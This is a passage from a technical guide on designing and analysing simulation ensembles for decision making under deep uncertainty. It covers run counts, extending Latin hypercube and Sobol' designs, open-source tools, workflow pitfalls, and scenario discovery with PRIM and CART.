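| 10 | 0.57 | 3.4 times |
| 20 | 0.31 | 9 times |
| 40 | 0.14 | 140 times |

If ten runs per input give a poor fit, a moderate number of extra runs probably won't make it good. For example, in a model of Arctic sea ice with 13 inputs, going from 69 to 157 successful runs left the largest error for two of the four outcomes at nearly half the range.

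Harari, Bingham and colleagues (2018), in *Computer Experiments*, object that the rule of ten runs per input rests on strong unstated assumptions. With 20 inputs it gives 200 runs, but a linear model with every main effect and two-input interaction has 211 coefficients, too many to estimate from 200 runs. They also calculated how many runs an emulator needs to bring its typical error down to 5% of the outcome's standard deviation. The yeast model needed at least 21 runs, and a rougher function needed at least 112. Both have four inputs, so the rule gives 40 runs for each.

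Ten runs per input is still a sensible place to start, because that many will show whether the problem is easy. To decide what to do next, Loeppky, Sacks and Welch (2008), in a longer report version of their paper, suggest using the fitted emulator to generate artificial outcomes at the same input combinations, then checking how well an emulator predicts them. If the errors are similar to the error on the real model, repeating the simulation with more runs shows how many to add. If the error on the real model is much larger, the model probably violates the emulator's assumptions, and more runs are unlikely to fix that.

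### Runs for finding a region

When the aim is to find where a plan fails, the size of the failure region matters more than the number of inputs. Suppose a plan fails only when three inputs are all in the top fifth of their ranges. The region has a volume of 0.2³ = 0.008, whether the model has three inputs or thirty. The chance that n random runs all miss it is

(1 − 0.008)ⁿ,

which is 45% for 100 runs. An analyst with ten inputs who follows the ten-per-input rule therefore has almost an even chance of never seeing the failure. A Latin hypercube barely helps, lowering the chance to 43%. With 1,000 random runs, about eight land in the region on average, and the chance of missing it falls to 0.03%.

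| Inputs that must be in their top fifth | Volume | Random runs for a 95% chance of at least one hit | Runs for 20 hits on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.2 | 14 | 100 |
| Two | 0.04 | 74 | 500 |
| Three | 0.008 | 373 | 2,500 |
| Four | 0.0016 | 1,871 | 12,500 |

For small regions, the third column is close to 3 divided by the volume, which is easy to remember.

One hit shows that the failure exists but gives little information about its extent. Analysts usually want to know a region's density, the share of runs inside it that are of interest. If six of the eight runs in a region are failures, the estimated density is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval is 35% to 97%. With 60 failures in 80 runs, the interval is 64% to 84%, and with 600 in 800, it is 72% to 78%. Even if all eight of eight runs are failures, the interval extends down to 63%. These intervals assume that the analyst chose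 the region before seeing the outcomes. Analysts who search for the region with the most failures will tend to overestimate its density.

Moallemi and colleagues repeat a rule of thumb from sensitivity analysis that fits this purpose better. Under this rule, methods that sort runs by outcome and compare their inputs need 100 to 1,000 runs per input, or 600 to 6,000 runs for six inputs. If the model is too slow for that, the analyst can run a smaller ensemble first, then add runs where the early results look interesting.

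### Comparing plans

Running every plan in every future takes as many runs as the number of plans times the number of futures. *Empowering Participatory Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Bonham, 2023) compared 463 plans for operating Lake Mead, the largest reservoir on the Colorado River, in 500 futures, which makes 231,500 runs. An earlier study of the Colorado River basin needed two months of continuous computing.

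It would help to know whether fewer futures lead to the same conclusions. A 2018 conference paper by Moallemi and colleagues is sometimes a starting point, but it is a literature review with no experiment of its own. They assumed that the sampling method and the number of runs can affect the conclusions, and found that few exploratory studies had discussed either choice systematically. In a related journal paper, *An agent-monitored framework for the output-oriented design of experiments in exploratory modelling* (2018), Moallemi, Elsawah and Ryan reported that results are sensitive to the design, but their example concerned the choice of ranges.

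McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, tested how the number and arrangement of futures affect robustness results. They used a simple model of a town that pollutes a lake, with five uncertain inputs and 4,611 pollution plans. They built sets of 20 to 100 futures that were spread evenly, clustered around four points, or lined up from the best conditions to the worst, and made about 83 million runs. The arrangement often changed a plan's robustness score by more than 10%, but it usually had little effect on how the plans ranked. The number of futures mattered less than their arrangement, though the test didn't go beyond 100.

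Bonham tested the effect of the number of futures by drawing subsets of 50 to 450 futures from the original 500, with 30 subsets of each size, and ranking the plans again using the existing results. He counted a ranking as accurate if its rank correlation with the full ranking was at least 0.975. At that threshold, about one pair of plans in 80 changes order if no plans tie.

The number of futures needed depended on how the plans were scored. When the score was the share of futures in which a plan met a target, 50 to 300 futures were enough, depending on the target. Another score was the 90th percentile, across futures, of how far a plan fell short of the best plan in each future. It needed at least 400 futures, and even 450 often weren't enough when it was applied to the largest annual water shortage. This makes sense because a 90th percentile depends on the worst tenth of the futures, which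 is only five in a set of 50.

These numbers are probably too low for other studies to copy. A subset of 450 futures contains nine tenths of the full set of 500, so some of the agreement is automatic, and the ranking from all 500 may be inaccurate. Still, both studies suggest that analysts need fewer runs to rank plans than to map where each plan fails.

### Repeating runs of a stochastic model

Some models include random events, so the same inputs give a different outcome each time. The analyst must then divide the budget between new input combinations and repeats of old ones. Suppose N runs consist of N/r randomly chosen combinations, each repeated r times. The variance of the average outcome is

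(rB + W)/N,

where B is the variance of the expected outcome between combinations and W is the variance between repeats. It is smallest when r = 1. If B and W are equal, making ten repeats of each combination instead of one raises the variance by a factor of 5.5. For averages, and for most emulators, new combinations are therefore the better use of runs.

Measuring the randomness itself requires repeats. If a plan fails in a single run, the analyst can't tell whether it always fails under those conditions or was unlucky. Even ten repeats give only a rough estimate. If the true chance of failure is 50%, the observed share of failures has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points.

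A good compromise is to repeat only part of the design. Williamson (2015), in *Exploratory ensemble designs for environmental models using k-extended Latin Hypercubes*, recommends this for climate models, whose results depend on the starting state of the air and oceans. The analyst repeats a small space-filling subset of the runs with different starting states. Repeating one central run many times would be misleading, because the effect of the starting state varies across the input space. Saves, Mastio and colleagues (2026) also check the variability of outcomes early in their procedure for models that simulate individual agents, and in their predator-prey example they do this before training any emulator.

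When comparing plans, the analyst should also give every plan the same random events where the model allows it, so that differences between plans are less likely to be due to chance.

### Adding runs to a finished design

Analysts often find they need more runs, so it helps to choose a design they can extend. *How many runs?*, a guide for users of the mergen design software, advises starting small for this reason.

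A Sobol' design is easy to extend. After running the first 128 points, the analyst runs points 129 to 256 of the same sequence, and the full set is as balanced as if all 256 had been planned at once. The new points must use the same scrambling as the original ones, so the analyst should save the random seed.

A Latin hypercube needs more care, because its slices depend on the number of runs. Williamson describes a method by Sallaberry and coauthors that doubles the design. It cuts every slice in half. Each old run occupies one half, and the new runs go into the empty halves. Here is a small example with four old runs and four new ones:

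| Run | Slices out of four | Slices out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 3 |
| Old 2 | 1, 3 | 3, 6 |
| Old 3 | 2, 0 | 4, 0 |
| Old 4 | 3, 2 | 7, 5 |
| New 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 4 |
| New 6 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |
| New 7 | 2, 3 | 5, 7 |
| New 8 | 3, 1 | 6, 2 |

The analyst first draws a second four-run Latin hypercube, which gives the middle column for the new runs. That column and the existing runs determine the last column. For example, run 5 is in slice 0 of the first input, which covers eighths 0 and 1. Run 1 already uses eighth 0, so run 5 gets eighth 1. Together, the eight runs use every eighth of both inputs once.

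Doubling the design by halving each slice works only if the old runs are at random positions in their slices, because a run at the midpoint lies on the boundary between the two halves. A design with runs at the midpoints can be tripled instead, since each old run then sits in the middle third of its slice.

Doubling gets expensive quickly, from 200 runs to 400 to 800. Williamson's k-extended Latin hypercubes grow in equal blocks instead, but the analyst has to fix the final number of blocks in advance (the k in the name is that number). His illustration has two inputs and five blocks of eight runs:

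1. Draw a well-spaced Latin hypercube of eight runs.
2. Draw another set of eight cells that forms a Latin hypercube and fits well with the first. Cut each cell into 5 × 5 = 25 smaller ones.
3. Rule out every small cell that shares a fine slice with an existing run. This leaves 16 in each large cell. Pick one at random and place a run in it.
4. Repeat for the remaining blocks. The number of available small cells falls to nine, then four, then one.

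The result is a 40-run Latin hypercube made of five eight-run Latin hypercubes. Each completed block covers the whole range of every input, although the combined runs form a full Latin hypercube only once the last block is complete. Williamson used the method for a 400-run ensemble of an ocean model. An analyst can also hold out one block to test an emulator fitted to the others, or choose one block to repeat.

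Adding a second, independent Latin hypercube of 200 runs to the first gives less even coverage but is usually harmless. Each of the original 200 slices then contains two runs, although about a quarter of the 400 half-slices stay empty. For an awkward number of extra runs, the analyst can search for points far from one another and from the completed runs. *Batch sequential designs for computer experiments* uses distance measures this way and also extends Latin hypercubes built from orthogonal arrays.

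Williamson doubts that a second round of runs should be space-filling. If half of a climate model's input space produces planets covered in ice, spreading the second round evenly would waste about half of its runs there.

### When to stop

Moallemi and colleagues describe two checks on whether an ensemble is large enough. In the first, the analyst repeats the analysis on subsets of the runs to see whether the results depend on their number. In the second, the analyst compares separate ensembles of equal size. Both are easy to turn into a stopping test:

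1. Write down the conclusions that matter, such as which inputs define the failure region, where the thresholds lie and which plan ranks first. Decide how much each could change without affecting the decision.
2. Split the ensemble in half and analyze each half separately. With Sobol' points, use the first and second halves of the sequence, and with a k-extended design, use whole blocks.
3. If the halves disagree by more than the limits, add a batch and analyze it on its own. Compare the result with the one from the earlier runs.
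4. Stop when the old and new runs agree, or when the remaining disagreement would not change the decision.

Some disagreement is just chance. In the Inland Empire study, the original plan failed in 60% of 200 runs. If those runs had been random draws, the failure rates of the two halves could easily have differed by 14 percentage points. Analyzing the new batch separately matters because the combined ensemble contains all the old runs, so doubling the 200 runs would normally move the overall failure rate by less than five points, even if the estimate were still fairly rough.

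The two halves can also agree because both missed the same thing. With 200 random runs, there is a 20% chance that every run misses the three-input failure region described above, and the test would then pass. As a rough guide, if none of n runs shows a certain kind of failure, the analyst can be 95% confident only that the failure occupies less than 3/n of the input space. For 200 runs, that limit is 1.5%, almost twice the volume of the three-input region.

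## Running the ensemble with open-source tools

With free software, an analyst can declare the inputs, plans and outcomes; generate the design; run the model on many processors; store the results; and pass them to the analysis. For a fast model with a few inputs, a short script is enough. *Space-filling Design* draws a Latin hypercube in five lines of R. A toolkit saves work when there are several plans to compare, the model runs in other software, or the runs need a computer cluster.

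Kwakkel's EMA Workbench tutorial, *General Introduction*, shows all of this on a version of the lake pollution model. Kwakkel declares five uncertain inputs with their ranges, five levers that set how much the town pollutes as the lake gets dirtier, four outcomes and three constants. The workbench calls a combination of uncertain inputs a scenario and a combination of levers a policy. One command runs 10 policies in each of 1,000 scenarios. The 10,000 runs took 34 seconds on ten parallel processes and produced a table of inputs with one row per run and a set of outcomes in the same order.

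### The main tools

EMA Workbench comes from Delft University of Technology. Its *Exploratory Modeling workbench* page lists connections to Excel and four simulation packages (Vensim, NetLogo, Simio and Vadere). The page still gives Python 3.9 as the minimum, but according to the *Changelog*, version 3.0 needs Python 3.12 and is not fully compatible with older scripts. The workbench adds little computing time; in a benchmark of version 2.4.0, it ran a very simple model about 40,000 times a second.

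Rhodium is a Python library for Robust Decision Making and exploratory modeling. Hadjimichael, Gold and colleagues (2020) present it in *Rhodium* as a way to find robust plans and describe their weaknesses. In the lake example from Project Platypus' *Rhodium* page, the analyst states whether each outcome should be high or low and requires reliability of at least 0.95. The library can then search for good plans as well as test given ones. Hadka, Herman and colleagues (2015) introduced OpenMORDM, an R library with similar aims, in *An Open Source Framework for Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*.

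TMIP-EMAT is a toolkit for travel forecasters. The US Federal Highway Administration promotes it in *Employing Exploratory Techniques with Travel Forecasting Models* (2022) as a way to do exploratory analysis with models that planners have mostly used for single predictions. It can fit an emulator to the runs and stores designs and results in a database. TMIP-EMAT builds on version 2 of EMA Workbench, so it is safer to install the two toolkits separately.

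Other tools cover only some of the steps. SALib generates designs for sensitivity analysis and computes the results, but the user runs the model separately in between. SciPy, the standard scientific library for Python, has a module called qmc that generates Latin hypercubes and low-discrepancy sequences and measures the discrepancy of a design. It returns the square of the centered discrepancy, so the 0.0196 in SciPy's *LatinHypercube* example corresponds to 0.14 on the scale used earlier. The R package lhs, described in *Latin Hypercube Samples* by Carnell (2026), creates Latin hypercubes and adds runs to existing ones.

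| Tool | Language | Main use | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMA Workbench | Python | The whole workflow | 3.0, documentation dated March 2026 |
| Rhodium | Python | Finding and testing plans | 1.4.0 |
| OpenMORDM | R | Finding and testing plans | Introduced in 2015 |
| TMIP-EMAT | Python | The whole workflow for travel models | Builds on EMA Workbench 2 |
| SALib | Python | Sensitivity analysis | 1.6.0 |
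| SciPy qmc | Python | Designs and discrepancy | 1.18.1 |
| Carnell's lhs | R | Creating and extending Latin hypercubes | 1.3.0 on CRAN, R's main archive (April 2026); 1.4.0 on the author's site (June 2026) |

Two more specialized R packages are MaxPro, which builds maximum projection designs, and sdtoolkit, which searches finished ensembles for the conditions that lead to an outcome. OpenMOLE, which distributes runs across many computers, can generate both Latin hypercubes and Sobol' points.

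EMA Workbench is a sensible default for comparing plans in Python. If there is only one plan and the model is a Python function, SciPy and a loop are enough.

### From a model function to a saved ensemble

The workflow below runs four plans in 200 futures. It is pseudocode, so the details depend on the language and toolkit.

```
inputs = name, lower bound, upper bound and scale of each uncertain input
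plans  = [plan 1, plan 2, plan 3, plan 4]      # chosen, not sampled

U = latin_hypercube(runs = 200, columns = number of inputs, seed = 42)
X = U converted to each input's range and scale
R = 200 whole numbers drawn with seed = 43     # one per future
save inputs, constants, plans, U, X, R and all software versions

for each future i and each plan p, in parallel:
    try:
        y = model(X[i], p, seed = R[i]);  status = "ok"
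    if the model crashes:
        y = missing;  status = the error message
    return one row: i, p, X[i], R[i], y, status

check that there are 200 × 4 = 800 rows
save all the rows, then analyze a copy
```

Changing one input at a time is a useful way to check that the outcomes respond before starting the full ensemble. TMIP-EMAT's *Experimental Designs* page recommends such runs for debugging, and the toolkit can generate them automatically.

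The list R matters only for models with random events. Every plan gets the same seed in a given future, so in the lake model all four plans are run with the same random inflows of pollution. A similar recipe in the migration guide for Mesa, a Python library for simulating individual agents, draws five seeds from one master seed and passes them to the model.

The loop also has to continue when a run crashes. *Tutorial 7* from JGCRI, a US climate research institute, shows that the obvious way of collecting parallel results stops at the first failed run, and instead collects successes and errors in separate lists. EMA Workbench has an error type for failed runs that, according to its *ema_exceptions* page, carries both a message and the input combination that caused the failure.

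On Windows, parallel runs fail if the model function is defined in a Jupyter notebook. Kwakkel solves this by moving the function to its own file and importing it.

### What to record

Another person should be able to rebuild the ensemble without asking its author anything. That takes the following:

- The range, units and scale of every input, and the value of every constant. Kwakkel's tutorial sets one constant, alpha, to 0.41, but the model's own default is 0.4, so a reader who had only the model code would use the wrong value.
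- The design method, including any optimization. SciPy can improve a Latin hypercube after drawing it, but warns that this may not preserve all of its properties.
- The seed, and whether the points are scrambled. In SciPy, turning scrambling off only moves a Latin hypercube's points to the middle of their slices. The shuffles are still random, so the design still needs a seed.
- The number of futures, plans and repeats, and how they combine. "1,000 runs" could mean 1,000 futures with one plan or 100 futures with ten.
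- The exact version of the model. In the lake code, the formula for inertia takes the absolute value of a true-or-false comparison, which has no effect, so a large cut in pollution counts as a small change. This is probably a misplaced parenthesis. If someone corrects it, the inertia results may change even though every input and seed stays the same.
- The versions of the toolkit and the libraries it uses.
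- Every failed run, with its inputs and error message.
- The raw outcomes. If the file says only that a plan failed, nobody can later move the threshold that defines failure.

Analysts should save the design itself as well as the seed, because samplers change between versions and the same seed can then produce a different design. SALib's *Changelog* records an adjustment to one of its main samplers in version 1.4.5 and an earlier fix to the first row of its Sobol' sequences. EMA Workbench 3.0 overhauled its sampling. The design file is small, with 1,200 numbers for 200 runs and six inputs.

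NVIDIA's *Space-filling sweeps (Sobol, Latin Hypercube)* guide has a good, compact example for a tool that tests language model servers. Its nine lines of settings specify the method, number of samples, seed, scrambling, and each input's range, with a log scale where one applies. The tool also writes a file describing the design each time it runs.

### Errors that are easy to miss

Many workflow mistakes produce a complete-looking table of results. The analyst has to look for them on purpose.

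If the analyst doesn't set a seed, SciPy draws a new one from the operating system each time. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory publishes a sample generator that calls SciPy's Latin hypercube this way, so running it twice gives two different designs. That does little harm if the analyst saved the first one. An unset seed inside the model is worse, because it affects the outcomes. The lake model has no seed by default, so two plans tested in the same future get different inflows, and part of the difference between their results is random. The analyst can detect this by repeating a few runs with identical inputs and checking whether the outcomes change.

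**Crashed runs.** Crashes rarely happen at random, so deleting them can empty a whole region of the input space. The lake model shows how. In each run, it looks for the critical pollution level between 0.01 and 1.5, using a search routine that stops with an error unless the function it is solving has opposite signs at the two ends. Let b be the share of pollution the lake removes each year, and q the steepness with which its sediment returns pollution to the water. The search then fails whenever

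b > 1.5^(q−1) / (1 + 1.5^q).

When q is 2, this limit is 0.46. Kwakkel's range for b stops at 0.45, so his runs don't crash. If an analyst extends the range to 0.6, keeps q between 2 and 4.5, and drops the runs that crash, about 154 of 1,000 futures disappear, including 71% of those with b above 0.5 and all of those with b above 0.574.

The missing futures are those in which the lake clears pollution fastest, so the remaining futures make plans look worse than they are. A plan that fails in 300 of the 846 remaining futures appears to have a failure rate of 35%, but the correct rate is 30% if the plan would have succeeded in all the missing ones.

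The first sign of crashed runs is a row count below the planned number. The analyst should then plot the crashed runs against the inputs, or treat "crashed" as the outcome of interest and search for the input conditions that lead to it, as for any other failure. After fixing the model, the analyst needs to repeat only the crashed runs.

Some runs fail without crashing and return values that look like real results. Two of the levers in the lake example are divisors with a lower limit of zero. An unscrambled Sobol' design of the levers starts with every lever at its minimum, so its first policy divides by zero. Python prints a warning and continues. Two of the four outcomes are missing, but reliability, the share of years in which the lake stays below its critical level, is reported as 0.01, which could be mistaken for the result of a very poor policy. With 10 policies and 1,000 scenarios,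 this error would add 1,000 false failures. Analysts should check for runs in which only some outcomes are missing, and look closely at values that repeat exactly.

If the analyst declares levers as the wrong type, they can end up in the design for the uncertain inputs. Counting the distinct plans in the results will reveal this error, since an ensemble meant to compare four plans should contain exactly four. Even when the levers are declared correctly, asking EMA Workbench for ten policies produces ten combinations drawn from the lever ranges, which may not include any plan that the decision makers are considering. To test specific plans, the analyst has to supply them.

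EMA Workbench's *evaluators* page explains that the toolkit runs every plan in every future by default, but can instead pair the two lists, repeating the shorter one until the longer one runs out. With four plans and 200 futures, pairing gives 200 runs instead of 800, and each plan gets a different set of 50 futures.

The sampler used in a study may differ from the one reported. TMIP-EMAT's default is a Latin hypercube that follows any probability distributions the user has declared. If an input has a symmetric triangular distribution, only four of 200 runs will fall in the lowest tenth of its range, compared with 20 under even sampling. The "ulhs" option ignores the declared distributions and spreads the runs evenly. If the analyst used this option, a histogram of each input should be flat on the intended scale.

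The name "Sobol" is similarly confusing because it can refer to Sobol' points or to a design for computing Sobol' sensitivity indices. SALib builds the second kind by taking pairs of points and swapping one input at a time between them. In its quick-start example, which has three inputs, asking for 1,024 samples produces 8,192 runs. Many of these runs differ from another run in only one input, so they fill the space much less evenly than 8,192 ordinary Sobol' points would.

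The model in a tutorial for GAMA, a platform for agent-based models, appends its results to an existing file. If the analyst changes a parameter range and reruns the ensemble without renaming or removing that file, the file will contain results from both ensembles. The table will then have too many rows, and run numbers may repeat.

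## Finding the conditions behind an outcome with PRIM and CART

A finished ensemble is a large table of inputs and outcomes. Scenario discovery searches that table for simple input conditions that separate the runs of interest from the rest. In the Inland Empire study, this search traced about 120 failures to three conditions on precipitation, percolation and imported water.

According to *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026), RAND researchers developed scenario discovery in the 2000s as an alternative to writing scenarios first and then working out their consequences. The analyst labels the runs of interest, uses an algorithm such as PRIM or CART to search for input ranges that capture them, then chooses a result and tests it. If the ensemble includes several plans, each plan needs its own search, because conditions that make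 one plan fail may not affect another.

### Coverage and density

Runs of interest get the label 1 and all others get 0, usually based on a threshold for one outcome. In a road-building example, TMIP-EMAT assigns 1 to runs with net benefits above zero, so the runs of interest can be successes as well as failures.

The algorithm then looks for a box, which is a set of ranges for some of the inputs. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, gives the example "growth above 0.5 and efficiency below 0.4". Any input without a stated range can take any value. Two ratios measure how well a box fits:

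coverage = runs of interest in the box / all runs of interest

density = runs of interest in the box / all runs in the box

Suppose an ensemble has 200 runs, of which 50 are of interest, and a box holds 40 runs, of which 30 are of interest. The box's coverage is 30/50 = 60% and its density is 30/40 = 75%. Runs of interest make up 25% of the whole ensemble, so they are three times as common in the box as in the ensemble, but the box misses 20 of them.

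A good box should also be easy to explain. Interpretability has no agreed measure, so analysts usually count the boxes and the inputs they restrict. Ter Horst and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from scenario planning of at most three or four scenarios, each built on two or three uncertainties.

The three aims conflict. Enlarging a box to include more runs of interest usually brings in other runs, which raises coverage and lowers density. Adding more conditions or more boxes can improve both ratios but makes the result harder to explain.

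### Peeling and pasting with PRIM

The most widely used algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM, which Friedman and Fisher (1999) introduced in *Bump hunting in high-dimensional data*. It works as follows:

1. Start with a box that contains every run.
2. For each input, find the slice of the box with the lowest 5% of values and the slice with the highest 5%. Six inputs give 12 slices, each with 10 of the 200 runs at first.
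3. Remove the slice whose removal leaves the highest density. This is called peeling.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the smaller box, and save every box along the way. Stop when the box would fall below a minimum size, often 5% of all runs.
5. Try adding small slices back to the faces of the box, and keep any that raise the density. This is called pasting.
6. Plot the coverage and density of the saved boxes and choose one.

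The method is "patient" because each peel removes only a small share of the remaining runs. Going from 200 runs to 50 takes about 27 peels, so one bad peel has a limited effect. Pasting can undo some early peels that prove mistaken once the other inputs have been narrowed.

Choosing the peel that leaves the highest density of runs of interest works badly when an input is a switch, because removing one of its two settings takes away about half the runs. Suppose 50 of 200 runs are of interest. Removing one setting leaves 100 runs with 30 of interest, a density of 30%. Peeling an ordinary slice of ten runs, none of them of interest, leaves 50 in 190, or 26%. The original rule therefore removes the switch setting, and 20 runs of interest are lost. The rule on EMA Workbench's *prim* page divides the gain in density by the amount of data removed. It selects the slice, which gains 0.13 percentage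 points per run removed, compared with 0.05 for the switch.

The choice of box depends on its purpose. An agency that wants warning signs for most failures needs high coverage, while one that wants to know when a plan will almost certainly fail needs high density. Kwakkel (2018), in *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, objects that PRIM optimizes only density and leaves the analyst to consider coverage and interpretability afterwards, so a better compromise may never appear among the saved boxes. He proposes searching directly for good combinations of all three.

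### Splitting with CART

Classification and Regression Trees, or CART, is an older algorithm that divides the whole input space into boxes. It tries every threshold on every input, splits the runs at the best one, and then treats each of the two groups the same way. The best split is the one that leaves the purest groups, usually according to the Gini measure. If a share p of a group's runs is of interest, its Gini impurity is

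G = 2p(1 − p),

which is 0 for a pure group and 0.5 for an even mix.

The 200-run ensemble has p = 0.25 and G = 0.375. Suppose a split at 0.8 on one input puts 40 runs on the upper side, 30 of them of interest. The upper side then has G = 0.375, and the lower side, where 20 of the 160 runs are of interest, has G = 0.219. The average weighted by size is 0.2 × 0.375 + 0.8 × 0.219 = 0.25, so the split reduces impurity by 0.125. CART makes this split if no other reduces impurity more.

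A fully grown tree has many small groups that fit accidents in the data. Pruning merges them again, for example by minimizing

misclassified runs + λ × number of groups,

where a larger λ gives a smaller tree. This can hide useful differences. If a further split divides the 160 runs into 40 with 15 of interest and 120 with 5, both groups still consist mostly of other runs. The number of misclassified runs stays at 20, and pruning removes the split, even though runs of interest are nine times as common in one group as in the other.

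CART also uses up runs quickly. Four successive even splits reduce 200 runs to about 12, whereas four peels leave 163.

### A worked example on renewable energy

In 2010, Bryant and Lempert applied PRIM to a model of a proposed US requirement to get 25% of electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources. The runs of interest were those in which the requirement was unusually expensive. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* repeats the analysis with their data, which has nine inputs and 882 runs, of which 89 (10%) are of interest.

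PRIM produced a series of boxes, including these:

| Box | Inputs restricted | Runs in box | Runs of interest | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting box | 0 | 882 | 89 | 100% | 10% |
| Box 21 | 4 | 87 | 67 | 75% | 77% |
| Last box | 6 | 45 | 45 | 51% | 100% |

The last box has perfect density but misses nearly half the expensive runs and takes six conditions to describe. Following the original study, the tutorial chose box 21. Its four conditions are below, with the results of two tests of whether each one belongs there:

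| Input | Range in the ensemble | Range in box 21 | Quasi-p-value | Resamples that restrict it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total biomass | 450 to 998 | below 756 | under 0.00001 | 10 of 10 |
| Demand elasticity | −0.80 to −0.20 | above −0.42 | under 0.00001 | 10 of 10 |
| Price of backstop biomass | 90 to 200 | above 150 | under 0.00001 | 10 of 10 |
| Cost of cellulosic fuel | up to 134 | above 73 | 0.16 | 9 of 10 |

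The first three conditions are easy to interpret together. The requirement is expensive when biomass is scarce, the fallback supply costs a lot, and consumers barely reduce demand as prices rise.

The fourth condition adds little, and the tutorial dropped it. Without it, the box has 95 runs, 68 of them expensive, so coverage rises to 76% and density falls to 72%. A second search, on the 787 runs outside this box, found nothing useful. The best candidate had a density of 35%, below the required 80%, so 21 expensive runs remained unexplained.

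CART divided the same data into eight groups. Only one consisted mostly of expensive runs (54 of 84), and it had low demand responsiveness and a backstop price above 148. A neighboring group, with somewhat more responsive demand and a price above 171, had 20 expensive runs out of 46. Together, the two groups cover 83% of the expensive runs at a density of 57%. The higher price threshold in the second group suggests that the true boundary is slanted, with a higher price needed where demand responds more. CART never split on total biomass, but PRIM restricted it in every resample, so an input that is missing from a tree may still matter.

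### Conditions that appear by chance

PRIM compares so many slices that some look useful by chance. In the earlier box with 40 runs, 30 of them of interest, a 5% slice contains two runs. If an input has no effect, the chance that neither run in a slice is of interest is (10/40) × (9/39), or about 6%. Ten such inputs have 20 slices, so the chance that at least one slice contains no runs of interest is roughly 70%. Removing that slice would raise the density from 75% to 79% and add a meaningless condition to the box.

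The quasi-p-value measures how easily a condition could have appeared by chance. Without the condition on cellulosic cost, 71.6% of the runs in the box are of interest. The condition keeps 87 of those runs, including 67 of interest. If it were irrelevant, the chance of doing at least that well would be

P(Binomial(87, 0.716) ≥ 67) = 0.16,

so a random selection of 87 runs would match it about one time in six. The "quasi" is a warning that the calculation ignores the search. PRIM chose this condition because it raised the density, so the true chance of such a result is higher than 0.16. A value of 0.03 would also be weak evidence, while 0.00001 is hard to explain by chance.

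The resampling test repeats PRIM on random subsets of the runs and counts how often each input is restricted in a box with similar coverage or density. PRIM restricted cellulosic cost in nine of ten subsets, despite that input's poor quasi-p-value. The tests can give different results because the subsets all come from the same 882 runs, so an accidental pattern in the full data tends to appear in most of them.

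Another remedy is to run PRIM repeatedly with randomly selected inputs and combine the results, as Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016) do in *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*. On three published cases, this performed better on new data than ordinary PRIM. If the model is fast enough, the most convincing check is to run it on new samples from the whole input space and recalculate the chosen box's coverage and density from those runs alone.

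### Tests on known shapes

In a real model nobody knows the true region, so researchers test the algorithms on shapes they have drawn themselves. In 2008 Lempert, Bryant and Bankes compared PRIM and CART on four arrangements of barrels, with three inputs and with ten. van Droffelaar (2020), in *A dependent sampling approach to Scenario Discovery*, gives the equations and explains the difficulty of each:

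- An upright barrel, which should cause no trouble.
- A tilted barrel, whose sides don't line up with any input.
- Two crossed barrels, which need three boxes because the first box removes the middle and cuts the other barrel in two.
- Two separate barrels, which PRIM may try to enclose in a single box.

Even the upright barrel can't be captured perfectly. It contains the points where

16x₁² + 16x₂² + x₃² < 1,

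with each input between −0.5 and 0.5, and takes up 18% of the cube. The smallest box around it has 100% coverage but only 72% density, while the largest box that fits inside has 100% density and 52% coverage. A low score on a real model may therefore reflect a round region rather than a poor search. For the separate barrels, a single box around both has a density of about 23%, but two boxes reach 64%.

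*Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (Torres Lahoz, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the evidence favors CART on coverage and density, but favors PRIM for policy work because CART often needs an impractical number of boxes.

ter Horst and colleagues ran a newer comparison on a tilted rectangle and a barbell, each with two inputs and 10,000 Latin hypercube points. They blurred the edges by relabeling some points just outside each shape. They also tested HHCART(D), a version of CART that can make slanted splits:

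| Shape | Algorithm | Regions | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted rectangle | PRIM | 1 | 79% | 80% |
| Tilted rectangle | CART | 3 | 70% | 86% |
| Tilted rectangle | HHCART(D) | 2 | 80% | 84% |
| Barbell | PRIM | 2 | 68% | 93% |
| Barbell | CART | 4 | 77% | 90% |
| Barbell | HHCART(D) | 1 | 88% | 79% |

The slanted splits helped little. HHCART(D) did slightly better than PRIM on the rectangle, but it never found the four straight lines that define the shape, and its single region for the barbell took four inequalities, each involving both inputs. The researchers concluded that PRIM is still the algorithm of choice. Two shapes with two inputs each are weak evidence for that conclusion, especially since the researchers picked the PRIM boxes by hand, but the result shows that a more flexible algorithm may not find a simpler answer.

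### Slanted boundaries

When two inputs can substitute for each other, the boundary of the failure region is usually slanted. Suppose a plan fails when x₁ + x₂ is above 1.5, with both inputs between 0 and 1. The failures fill a triangle in one corner, and a box has to compromise:

| Both inputs above | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.60 | 92% | 72% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 100% |

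PCA-PRIM, which Siddhartha Dalal and colleagues proposed in 2013, rotates the axes before peeling. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a cloud of points is most and least spread out. The analyst has to apply this analysis to only the runs of interest, because the full set of runs in a space-filling design is spread about equally in every direction. In this example, one of the new axes is x₁ + x₂, and a single condition on it describes the region exactly.

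That condition is harder to explain than two separate ones, particularly if x₁ is a fuel price and x₂ is a growth rate. Ter Horst and colleagues add that PCA-PRIM handles categorical inputs poorly, and that a single rotation can't fit a boundary whose direction changes across the input space.

Logistic regression is another option, and the Reed Group's *Intro to Scenario Discovery* teaches it alongside gradient boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. It estimates the chance that a run is of interest as

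p = 1 / (1 + exp[−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b_k x_k)]).

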